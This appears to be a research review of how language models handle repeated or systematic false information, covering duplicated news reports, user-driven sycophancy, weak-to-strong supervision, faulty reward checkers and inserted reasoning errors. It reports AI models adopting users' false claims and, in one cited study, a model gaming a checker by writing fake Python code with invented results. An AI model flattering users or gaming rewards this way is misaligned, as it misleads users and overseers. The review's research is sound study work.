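Metales and colleagues examined 200,000 news articles and found that 18.9% had a near-copy from another outlet. To test whether models treat copies as independent confirmation, they wrote 80 false claims about invented people, so the models could not answer from memory. The table shows how often each model accepted the claims.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three wordings | Three copies, one outlet |
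|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 0% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 61% |

Each report came from a different invented outlet, except in the last column. The two smaller models accepted claims much more often when given three copies of a report, although three copies contained no more information than one. This effect disappeared for Llama 3.2 when all the copies came from one outlet. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more sensitive to wording, and accepted every claim when the three reports used different words. A person or program could therefore make one false article look like several sources by rewriting it.

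More copies did not always increase acceptance. Llama 3.2's acceptance fell at ten copies, possibly because the prompt was longer. Its acceptance of three copies also fell, to 40%, when seven reports on other topics were added. Phi4 stayed at 93% in that test, so length alone cannot explain Phi4's own fall. Repetition can also lower acceptance by looking strange. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), a bare wrong answer changed a model's answer 91.6% of the time when it appeared once and 74.7% when it appeared six times. When named speakers gave the wrong answer, the rate rose from 51.3% with one speaker to 62.7% with six.

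A note that all the reports came from the same wire story reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance of three copies to zero but had no significant effect on the two smaller models. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) points out that a second noisy report from the same source can still add some information, so counting every shared source exactly once would sometimes be too strict.

These experiments compare repeating a falsehood with stating it once, not with presenting several conflicting falsehoods. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) doesn't make that comparison either. It added one to three documents supporting the same false answer to two documents with correct answers, and the score of Llama-3.3-70B fell by 46% when the model read all the documents in one prompt. The number of false documents and the agreement between them increased together, so the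 experiment doesn't separate their effects.

No published study seems to have held the number of false documents fixed and varied only whether they agree with each other. Entity substitution would make this easy. A researcher could replace Germany with Taiwan in three passages about the First World War, or with Taiwan in one, Chile in another and Norway in the third. Both sets would contain equally many clues to the substitution, and a fourth, unaltered passage would give the model a correct source to follow.

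One experiment gives some idea of the effect of repetition by removing falsehoods instead of adding them. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), AI agents tried to schedule a meeting through a shared message board, where adversarial agents falsely claimed that one participant was travelling all week. The researchers revisited 220 cases in which an agent had accepted the claim, and asked the agent again.

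| Messages removed | False answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| The single most necessary message | 50% |
| A random set | 41% |
| The set chosen to remove repeated support | 2% |

The random and chosen sets contained the same number of messages, so the difference came from which messages the researchers removed. Removing one copy had little effect because others still supported the same claim. A tester who removed documents one at a time could wrongly conclude that none of them had misled the model.

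## Experiments with users' mistaken claims

A user's mistaken claim comes from the person the model is supposed to help, whereas false documents are often anonymous. A model might go along with the claim both because it looks like evidence and because training has rewarded agreement. Factual sycophancy means endorsing a user's false claim that the model would otherwise reject. To measure it, researchers first ask the question neutrally, as careful tests of false documents do.

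### Two standard probes

In one test, the user states a wrong belief along with the question, such as "I think the answer is B". In the other, the user challenges the model's correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", and sometimes also names a wrong alternative.

Both probes are systematic corruption. Although a prompt may contain only one false claim, the same kind of speaker pushes the model away from the correct answer on every question in the test, usually towards one particular wrong answer. In a real conversation, a user's mistakes may also be consistent with one another, as when a confused user swaps labels. A challenge that names no alternative, like a negated document, gives the model no specific wrong answer to adopt, so researchers can only count how often it abandons the correct one.

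The timing of a claim strongly affects how often models adopt it. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested the sentence "I think the answer is X", where X was a wrong option drawn at random. Models trained for conversation adopted X on 12% to 52% of the questions they could answer when the sentence came with the question, and on 61% to 100% when it came as a reply.

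Challenges that don't offer an alternative answer can be much less effective. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), they flipped 0.8% of Gemma-2-9B's correct answers and 10.7% of Mistral-7B's, the lowest rate for each model. They flipped 38.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers, similar to the 32.8% flipped by a stated wrong opinion.

### The explanation from human approval

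Early work on sycophancy dealt largely with opinions. In 2022, Perez and colleagues tested models with questions in which a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. According to Yao and colleagues, the 2022 study found that large models trained only to predict text already tended to agree with the user. Further training on human feedback neither increased this tendency nor removed it.

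In 2023, Sharma and colleagues connected sycophancy to the human ratings that developers use in training. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce responses that the second model rates highly. If people prefer responses that agree with them, the language model learns to agree. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred, and that optimising for predicted preferences could increase several forms of sycophancy. This became the standard explanation for sycophancy, which became widely known in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o.

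### Sycophancy as in-context updating

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) offers a different explanation, in which a sycophantic model gives a user's unsupported assertion too much weight, much as it might with any other source. In-context updating means changing an answer because of information in the context, whether or not the change is warranted. Models need this ability to use documents and accept corrections.

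The researchers tested two models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5) and two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna) on multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly without help. They then added a sentence supporting a plausible wrong answer, which they chose by having Llama-3.3-70B score the options and taking the highest-scoring wrong one. The questions have up to ten options, so a randomly chosen wrong answer would often have been one that no competent reader would consider.

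False claims from every type of source changed some answers. Experts, textbooks and groups of agreeing sources changed far more than the user did, although the user had somewhat more influence than an acquaintance with no credentials. A false result from a lookup tool was especially persuasive, and it swayed most models nearly as easily when the user reported it. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

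Models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record, with stated accuracies of 20%, 50% and 90%. This is reasonable up to a point. Suppose a question has ten options and a source is right with probability r, with its errors spread evenly over the nine wrong options. Its claim then multiplies the odds of the claimed answer, relative to any other, by

9r / (1 − r)

A claim multiplies the odds of the option it supports by 81 if it comes from the 90% source, 9 if it comes from the 50% source and 2.25 if it comes from the 20% source, so even the last provides a little evidence. But the errors in this experiment were plausible. If half of the 50% source's mistakes fall on the same tempting option, its claim for that option multiplies the odds by only 2. A careful reader should therefore give a claim less weight when it matches a common mistake.

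To test whether models were trying to please the user, Shapira and colleagues told the model either that the user would see its answer and might respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. The models passed comprehension checks on who would see the answer, and a points game tested whether they could use that information.

This counts against the idea that models flatter users only when users are watching. It is weaker evidence against a habit of agreement learned in training, which could persist when no user is watching. Both versions of the prompt also stated that only factual correctness affected the model's score, which may have reduced any effect of approval.

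### Models that resist users also resist corrections

Shapira and colleagues then compared how often models adopted the same answers from users and from credible sources. The model had first answered half of the questions wrongly, and for these the suggestion was correct. Opus 5 adopted the answer in 21% of cases when it came from a user and 27% when it came from a credible source. For Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%.

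These figures combine harmful changes with useful corrections, so they are not sycophancy rates, but they limit how high or low the rate of each could be. Even if Opus 5 rejected every false suggestion from a credible source, it accepted at most 54% of the true ones. Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 96% of the false suggestions from credible sources and at least 56% of those from users. A test that used only users' false claims would have favoured Opus 5 without measuring how many corrections it rejected.

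Instructions to avoid sycophancy had a similar side effect. Although they mentioned only the user, they also made models less likely to follow other sources. Among the four leading models, the reductions in following the user and in following other sources had a correlation of 0.87.

Shapira and colleagues next looked for a shared mechanism in two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They estimated what would happen to 512 sycophantic answers if they set a single weight, w, to zero. If ℓ is the model's loss on an answer, which rises as the answer becomes less likely, the estimated change in loss is

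−w × ∂ℓ/∂w

Out of billions of weights, they protected the ones that mattered most for ordinary answers, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest to zero. On new questions with the same kinds of pressure, the share of answers that flipped fell from 57% to 38% in Llama and from 51% to 29% in Qwen. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect.

The table shows how far different claims moved each model towards the suggested answer, before and after this pruning. Shifts are in log-odds, so a shift of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

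| Claim | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| User suggests the right answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Reliable source suggests a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Reliable source suggests the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

Pruning also reduced the effect of corrections from reliable sources, even though the examples used to select the weights contained no outside sources. In Llama, the effect of these corrections fell by 53% and the effect of users' false claims by 35%. In Qwen, the reductions were 25% and 42%, respectively. Accepting corrections and following false claims are therefore linked, but it may be possible to reduce one more than the other.

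A separate selection of weights, based only on reliable sources, overlapped with the original selection by 30% in Qwen and 39% in Llama. Repeating the original selection with new examples gave overlaps of 70% and 85%, while a selection based on recalling facts gave about 1%.

The pruned models could still learn arbitrary labels from demonstrations about as well as before. Learning from demonstrations and yielding to a claim may therefore depend on partly different weights. If so, tests with corrupted labels could poorly predict how a model responds to a mistaken user. But the check used only 100 questions per task, and both models did badly on one of the two tasks even before pruning.

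### Approval or overweighted evidence?

The two explanations make different predictions, although both could be partly right.

| What varies | If models seek approval | If models overweight weak evidence | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the claim | The user has the most influence | Better-supported sources have more | Experts outweigh users, but users outweigh acquaintances |
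| Audience | Models agree less in private | No difference | Little difference |
| Stage of training | Sycophancy appears with training on preferences | Deference appears earlier | Deference appears early; yielding to challenges mostly later |
| Model's certainty | Models yield even when certain | Models yield more when unsure | Both occur |
| User expresses only a wish | Models yield | Models do not yield | Two small models yield |

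The last row supports approval as the explanation. "I'd be pleased if you said B" gives no reason to think B is correct, so a model that was only weighing evidence should have ignored it. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, such wishes flipped Llama's answers about as often as the original forms of pressure did (58% against 57%), and Qwen's more often (74% against 51%). The comparison is rough because the original set also contained expressions of doubt and challenges after an answer.

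Evidence on the effect of training stages is mixed. Yao and colleagues compared 13 versions of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from base models, which have learned only to predict text, to the versions released to users. Every base model already moved towards claims that came with the question, and moved further when the claim was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. Later training rarely changed which types of claim had more influence. Across ten comparisons between types of claim, repeated on several datasets, the ranking was the same in the released model and its base model in 196 of 200 cases.

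When challenged, the base models mostly kept their answers, and every later version gave them up more often than its base model did. The change appeared during supervised fine-tuning, when models learn to imitate example responses. Subsequent training on preferences made models yield less often in one family and more often in another.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, also found that preference training was probably not the main cause of sycophancy. They ran three sycophancy tests on each of three open models, and preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. But they note that developers often train on example responses from models that have already been through preference training, so human approval may have an indirect influence.

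Yang and colleagues' base models abandoned correct answers 59% to 78% of the time when challenged. This conflicts with Yao and colleagues' findings, perhaps because Yang and colleagues used stronger challenges. Their written rebuttals escalated from simple disagreement to arguments and citations, so some of the models may have been responding to apparent evidence.

Merely mentioning an answer also has an effect, which neither explanation covers. Yao and colleagues included a control sentence, "One of the listed options is X", which doesn't endorse X. It moved models between half as far and just as far as a professor's endorsement of X did. *Check My Work?* (2025) found that options generally became more likely after a user mentioned them, however implausible they had been. Without such a control, a tester could mistake simple repetition of a word in the prompt for deference to a person.

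### Certainty, size and instruction tuning

A model changes its answer when a claim moves it by more than the lead that its original answer already had. De Marez and colleagues measure this lead as

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

A claim that reduces the lead by 2 changes the model's answer if the lead was 1, but not if it was 3. A low flip rate can therefore mean that the model is hard to influence or that its original answers had large leads.

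Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured certainty by asking seven models questions on four subjects, repeating each question 50 or 100 times. They then asked the question with four options and suggested a fifth, wrong one. When all of a model's original answers had agreed, it switched to the suggestion 10% to 29% of the time on average, depending on the subject, compared with 30% to 40% when its answers had varied.

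Guo and colleagues call it "pure sycophancy" when a model switches its answer despite being certain. That label seems too strong, because the user in the main test only asked the model to consider another option and expressed no belief for it to agree with. The role they give to uncertainty fits the results of *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), in which models gave in more often when their first answer had been wrong, and written reasoning protected correct answers more than incorrect ones.

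De Marez and colleagues tested how model size affects responses to plausible wrong answers, using 56 versions of open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. When an expert endorsed the wrong answer, 55% of correct answers flipped, compared with 21% when a majority endorsed it. When the user endorsed it, the rate rose from 17% if the user was very unsure to 47% if the user was very sure. Prompts that described the user or offered an unspecified reward, but endorsed no answer, flipped fewer than 1%. These control prompts never singled out the wrong option, so they do not rule out that merely mentioning it has an effect.

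Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, reduced the flip rate from 23.3% to 16.3% on the same items. In 17 of 23 pairs, the tuned model was more robust than its base model against whichever claim harmed it most, and five of the six exceptions had at most 4 billion parameters. Larger tuned models flipped less often, but size made little difference among base models.

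Most of the improvement came from a larger lead for the correct answer. A tuned model was about as easy to sway as its base model, relative to the spread of its leads. Yao and colleagues point out that a larger lead also makes wrong answers harder to correct. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that larger leads could help explain why some of their models resisted both users and credible sources.

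### Reducing sycophancy without blocking corrections

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested the trade-off between resisting unsupported claims and accepting evidence in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user suggested a wrong one without evidence, and how often it corrected a wrong answer after reading a relevant reference note. They then trained the models on pairs of better and worse responses to make them resist unsupported pressure.

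On fact-checking questions, this training reduced Llama-3.1-8B's yielding by 33 points, but also its use of correct notes by 54. On questions about lesser-known people and things, the same method reduced yielding by 42 points and increased the use of correct notes by 10. Across three of the models, the training reduced yielding in all twelve cases and the use of correct notes in nine, though some of those losses were small. It made the fourth model, Qwen3-8B, yield more often on every dataset.

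Training models to both resist pressure and use evidence helped, but it failed to improve both in seven of 16 cases. Ma and colleagues propose judging a method by its selectivity, meaning whether it makes models yield less to unsupported claims while still changing their answers when the evidence warrants it. They also adjusted the models' internal states in directions that separated the two behaviours, which produced modest gains that varied by model.

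Their measure of warranted updating used only notes that supported the correct answer. A model that followed every note would therefore get a perfect score, although it would also follow the false passages that Xie and colleagues wrote. A fuller test would include misleading notes.

The experiment also provides some evidence that a tendency to seek the user's approval doesn't fully explain why the models used the note. All four models used the same note less often when the user presented its contents as a personal opinion, with average drops of 7 to 15 points. If a tendency to agree with the user were the main reason, the models should have used the note more often when it was presented as an opinion.

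### Persuasive explanations

Mistaken users often give reasons, and even reasons with no content can change a model's answer. Shapira and colleagues tried replies such as "I reasoned that B follows from the key fact in the question", which never identify the fact. Replies in which the user claimed to have a reason flipped 72% of Qwen's answers, compared with 38% for other challenges made after the model had answered. For Llama, the rates were 90% and 85%.

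Believable mistakes may mislead models even more. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compared several justifications for wrong answers. A wrong solution that a model had produced in an earlier test misled models much more than reasoning written to contain fallacies.

Explanations also affect models that judge other models' answers. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 models an image, a question and a proposed answer, with or without an explanation. The judges did not receive the correct answer and had to check the proposed one against the image. The explanations supported the proposed answer whether it was right or wrong.

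| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Explanations made judges more willing to accept answers of both kinds. Cai and colleagues separate this willingness from the ability to tell right from wrong with two measures:

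willingness to reject = ½ × [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(correct answers rejected)]

ability to discriminate = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(correct answers rejected)

Here z converts a percentage to a position on the normal curve. For the averages in the table, a plain justification lowered the judges' willingness to reject answers from −0.46 to −0.84, while their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones rose only slightly, from 0.54 to 0.61. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, because the judges accepted more correct answers as well as more wrong ones.

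Cai and colleagues tried 41 persuasive techniques, including threats, and found no correlation between how persuasive the rhetoric was and how much it misled the judges. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when explanations were present. There was no user to please, so sycophancy is unlikely to explain the other judges' behaviour.

In a control condition of this experiment, Cai and colleagues paired answers with reasoning from other questions, which kept the style of the reasoning but made it irrelevant. All 14 judges became more inclined to reject answers, and they rejected correct answers 31 points more often. A tester who used only randomly assigned explanations would have concluded that explanations make judges stricter, even though relevant ones usually make them more lenient.

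### The missing random comparison

Few tests of mistaken users compare plausible wrong answers with random ones. De Marez and colleagues used only plausible wrong answers, while Yao and colleagues drew theirs at random. Shapira and colleagues used plausible wrong answers for the four leading models and random ones when testing how pruning affected updating in the two small models. Comparing these results cannot show how much plausibility matters, because the models and questions also differ.

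Guo and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They ranked the wrong options by how often each model chose them, then suggested the most popular, a random one or the least popular. Models switched most often to the most popular option. Models that had been certain of their answer generally responded similarly to random and least popular options, because they almost never chose most of the wrong options without a suggestion. A test with random wrong claims may therefore underestimate how often a model would follow a believable mistake.

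However, Guo and colleagues changed the original four options along with the suggestion. When the three wrong options were more plausible, the question itself may have been harder, as well as the user's claim more convincing. A cleaner test would keep the question, options, speaker and wording the same, and change only which wrong option the user endorses. It would also include prompts that mention each option without endorsing it, to measure the effect of mention alone.

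That test would isolate the effect of plausibility but not of consistency. To test consistency, a researcher could write two conversations, in each of which a user makes five equally plausible mistakes. The mistakes in the first would all follow from a single misunderstanding, such as reading a drug label's dose per day as a dose per tablet, while those in the second would be unrelated. If the model adopted more of the mistakes in the first conversation, their consistency would be the likely cause.

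## Experiments on training labels and reasoning steps

The experiments that come closest to changing the arrangement of errors while keeping their number fixed use training data. Most of this evidence is therefore only indirectly relevant to misleading context, because training permanently changes a model's weights, while a model reads context for a single answer.

### Performance gap recovered

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, they had a small model supervise a large one. They fine-tuned (further trained) the small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned the large model on those labels, errors included. They also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels to find the best it could do, its "ceiling".

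Their measure of success is performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the wrong labels did not lower its score. When a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, PGR was typically about 0.5. GPT-4 must therefore not have reproduced some of the errors it was trained on.

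### Six placements of the same number of errors

To find out which errors student models reproduce, Burns and colleagues made six sets of labels for each dataset, all with the same error rate. Every task had two classes, so a wrong label was always the other class, and the sets differed only in which items were mislabelled.

| Set | Mislabelled items |
|---|---|
| Weak model | Those that the weak model got wrong |
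| Random | A random selection |
| Longest prompts | Those with the most characters |
| Shortest prompts | Those with the fewest characters |
| Least confident | Those that the ceiling model was least sure about |
| Most confident | Those that the ceiling model got right with most confidence |

Performance gap recovered (PGR) varied widely between the sets. Students soon began to reproduce the errors when the longest prompts were mislabelled. With the weak model's errors, they often improved at first and learned the errors later. With random errors, they often kept improving throughout training.

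The difference arises because training rewards agreement with the labels, even when they are wrong. Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong. A student that answers every question correctly disagrees with 30% of its labels. If the wrong labels are all on the longest prompts, a student that reverses its answers on those prompts agrees with every label, so training favours that student. If the wrong labels are random, no such rule exists, and the correct rule still fits best. The student could memorise individual errors, but that would not help it predict the labels of new questions.

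Burns and colleagues tested this explanation with simple classifiers, using features that a mid-sized model had extracted from science questions. The supervisor used some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's labels exactly. The student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. The researchers then randomly flipped correct labels until they were as inaccurate as the supervisor's. Trained on these labels, the student became substantially more accurate than the labels themselves.

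A third version combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of a supervisor's labels. The student was nearly as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, so it had filtered out the random errors and learned the systematic ones. Random errors also do not reduce the effect of systematic ones. When Burns and colleagues added random noise to a weak language model's labels, the student imitated the weak model less well early in training but was no more accurate in the end.

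Larger student models reproduced fewer of a weak model's errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to imitate those errors. Human errors may be easier to imitate, because language models learn from text that people wrote. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that their main results may be too optimistic about human supervision.

### The supervisor's opinion in the prompt

To make imitation as easy as possible, Burns and colleagues added "I think this is {weak_label}. What do you think?" to every prompt, with the weak model's answer, "correct" or "incorrect", in place of {weak_label}. The training labels contained the same errors as before, so only the ease of imitating them changed. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002.

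The researchers also tried a training method that rewards confident answers, even when they contradict the supervisor. The method had achieved a PGR of about 0.8 on the original tasks, but averaged only 0.046 when the prompt contained the supervisor's opinion.

This test resembles a conversation in which a user makes a mistaken claim, because the error is in the context as well as in the training label. But training had always rewarded the students for agreeing with the sentence, whether or not it was right, so the test does not show how a model without that training would respond. The test suggests how training could produce sycophancy, since copying an opinion in the prompt is an easy rule to learn.

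### Which errors a student can correct

Later theory makes the role of imitation more precise. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, divide a supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it cannot. For a simple linear student, they prove that

student's error = its error with correct labels + the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent

where each term is a mean squared error. In one of their examples, supervisors with the same average error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in another. Those figures would result if the student had an error of 2 even with correct labels, and could represent 1 of the supervisors' 5 units of error in the first case and 4 in the second. In the second case, the student is worse than its supervisors.

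Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied ridge regression, which fits a linear model while penalising large coefficients. If the supervisor's penalty is too small, the supervisor fits noise in its own data, and a student with a suitable penalty can sometimes smooth out that noise. If the supervisor's penalty is too large, its coefficients shrink too far, and a student trained by the same method can never outperform it.

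Extra labels do not solve the problem if they share the same bias. In the framework of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), a student trained on biased weak labels does not generally converge on the correct answer as the data grow. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that, in practice, students with weak supervisors still do worse than students trained on correct labels.

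### Structured errors that did less harm

In *From Theory to Decision Rule*, Xu, James and Ryu (2026) compared structured and random errors, at the same rate, in the labels of medical images. The structured errors came from BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions. The researchers trained small image classifiers on either BiomedCLIP's labels or correct labels with random flips, then scored them by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

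| Images | AUC with structured errors, compared with random ones |
|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 0.09 to 0.11 lower |
| Skin lesions | 0.08 to 0.20 lower |
| Chest X-rays | 0.03 to 0.04 higher |

The X-ray task had 15 categories, most of them diseases, and BiomedCLIP mainly distinguished normal images from abnormal ones. A label for the wrong disease can still correctly mark an image as abnormal, whereas a random flip does not preserve that information. The half-permuted labels that Halawi and colleagues put in prompts may have been less harmful than random ones for a similar reason.

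### Faulty checkers

A model can also learn from faulty rewards. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the accepted answers more likely. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on arithmetic with a checker designed to make errors. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly just slowed learning. A checker that rejected correct answers in a particular format also mostly just slowed learning, because the models learned to avoid that format.

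Accepting wrong answers that followed a pattern did far more damage. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct checker but stalled at 64.3% when the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly". When the checker accepted any answer containing "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model learned to write imitation Python code followed by an invented result.

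Egashira and colleagues found that the error rate at the start of training did not predict the outcome. Training could collapse even if the checker initially made very few errors, because the model learned to trigger more of them. One checker with lopsided errors around the correct answer caused a collapse, while a symmetric version that made more errors caused only a plateau. This feedback does not occur in a single prompt, because the errors in it do not multiply as the model learns to exploit them.

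Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate, but the effects of random errors are not always mild. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of its training questions, compared with 75.9% without flips, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped the rewards for 30%.

Believable errors can appear less harmful than random ones. Egashira and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhu and Kang in which random reference answers ruined training, while a model's wrong answers only reduced the gains. But Gupta and Joshi report that 16.4% of those supposedly wrong answers were actually right. The true error rates therefore differed, which could partly explain why the model's answers did less harm.

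### Isolated and carried errors in reasoning

An error in a reasoning step can stay where it is or spread to later steps. In 27 + 48, the units add up to 15, so one writes 5 and carries 1, and the tens add up to 2 + 4 + 1 = 7. If someone miswrites the carried digit as 4 after finishing the sum, the answer is still 75. If they carry 4 while adding, the tens add up to 10 and the answer is 105. Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, call the first kind of error static noise and the second dynamic noise.

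They fine-tuned Pythia-410m, a small open model, on 20,000 worked solutions to arithmetic problems. The table shows what happened when every solution contained noise.

| Task | Static noise (share of digits altered) | Dynamic noise (chance of altering each new number) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Perfect accuracy at 70%, nothing learned at 90% | Nothing learned above 50% |
| Finding the median | Little effect at 25% | Unreliable at halving numbers above 30%, nothing learned above 50% |

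Havrilla and Iyer suggest that the model can use other steps to work around a misprint, but not when an early error has corrupted everything after it. When the examples had no worked steps, accuracy on addition fell in proportion to the share that contained noise.

The percentages in the two columns are not comparable, though. One altered number in a calculation can make many later lines wrong, so dynamic noise at 30% may produce far more than 30% wrong lines. Dynamic noise can also make the solutions much longer. Some of the extra harm may therefore come from the number of errors or the length of the text. A closer comparison would match the share of wrong lines, for example by replacing the errors that carry forward with the same number of unrelated misprints.

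Dynamic noise is also hard to detect one step at a time. In the example that ends in 105, every line after the wrong carried digit follows correctly from it. Someone who checked each line only against the one before it would find one mistake, although several numbers are wrong.

### From training to a single prompt

Havrilla and Iyer repeated the test by giving GPT-4 six worked examples in a prompt. With clean examples, GPT-4 answered 92% of additions correctly. Static noise had barely affected the fine-tuned model, but GPT-4's accuracy fell steadily towards zero as more of the six examples contained wrong digits. Dynamic noise ruined performance even when few of the examples contained it.

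Dynamic noise was the more harmful kind in both settings, but models tolerated less noise in the prompt than in training. The two tests used different models, so the method alone does not explain the difference. The number of examples probably also matters. In a simulation in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a student with 75 weakly labelled examples learned its training labels perfectly but did little better than its teacher on new items. With 2,000 examples, it eventually outperformed the teacher. Six examples, or even 40, may be too few for random errors to average out.

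Knowledge from training can make up for a shortage of examples, as it probably did when Min and colleagues used random labels. GPT-4 could add numbers without examples, but it had to learn Havrilla and Iyer's step-by-step format from the prompt. Resistance to random errors in a prompt may therefore depend more on how familiar the task is than on the model's ability to average out errors.

Some systematic errors may do less harm in a prompt than in training. A model trained on thousands of examples can learn that the long ones have reversed labels, but eight demonstrations in a prompt would hardly reveal the pattern. A stated opinion is different because a model can copy it without working out a rule.

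Burns and colleagues also put weak labels in prompts, using five demonstrations on each of seven language tasks. As in training, accuracy was lower than with correct labels and improved when a stronger supervisor supplied the labels. The largest students did about as well as after ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels, or better. But these prompts contained only the weak model's own errors, with no random errors at the same rate for comparison, so the six placements are still evidence only about training.

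### Errors inserted into a model's reasoning

Each thought a reasoning model writes becomes context for the next. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted four kinds of unhelpful text at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. They tested five DeepSeek R1-Distill models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and programming. The examples below are for a question about the value of a polynomial at 8.

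| Inserted thought | Example | How easily models identified it | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | Remarks about breaking down the problem, with no content | Most easily | Smaller |
| Irrelevant | A solution to a question about photosynthesis | Easily | Among the largest |
| Misdirecting | The value of a different polynomial at 6 | Less easily | Among the largest when inserted in full |
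| Incorrect | An attempt that reaches the wrong answer, 1/9 | Least easily | Among the largest |

Without an inserted thought, every model's average accuracy was above 70%. In the worst case, the insertion removed 92% of a model's original accuracy. Large models almost always identified irrelevant thoughts when asked to assess them, yet often continued them when they appeared in their own reasoning. In 28 of the 30 failures that the researchers examined from the 70-billion-parameter model, it carried on in the style of the inserted text.

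Larger models were more vulnerable to short irrelevant thoughts. When the researchers inserted only the first tenth of an irrelevant thought, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. Two other model families showed a similar pattern. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after incorrect or full misdirecting thoughts raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points, but the models still reached at most about half their original accuracy.

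The irrelevant thoughts came from randomly chosen questions, so they were closer to random corruption than the incorrect ones were, but they still did some of the worst damage. In search results, random passages usually did less harm than passages that resembled the question. A model may be able to ignore an irrelevant document but treat text in its own reasoning as work it has already begun. If so, the source of an error could matter more than its resemblance to the question. But the four kinds of thought also differed in length and content, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of structure.

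### Random and likely errors in code

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, kept the number of errors fixed and varied how likely the model rated them. A diffusion language model fills in a whole passage over several rounds and can return to earlier words. The researchers trained one to detect errors by replacing some words and symbols in its training text with random ones. They then had it repair short programs in which they had changed one to five items, such as a plus sign or a variable name. After four rounds, it repaired 28.6% of the programs with a single error, compared with 24.3% after the same amount of ordinary training.

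The test errors were random substitutions of the same type, so the model might have learned only to recognise random noise. Zhang and colleagues therefore rebuilt the test with wrong items that the original model had ranked among its five most likely choices. On one set of programs, the original model assigned the new wrong operators about 975 times the probability of random ones.

| Measure | Share of the advantage that remained with likely errors |
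|---|---|
| An error is among the six items the model trusts least | 85% |
| The program works after four rounds of repair | 72% |
| The item the model trusts least is an error | 48.5% |

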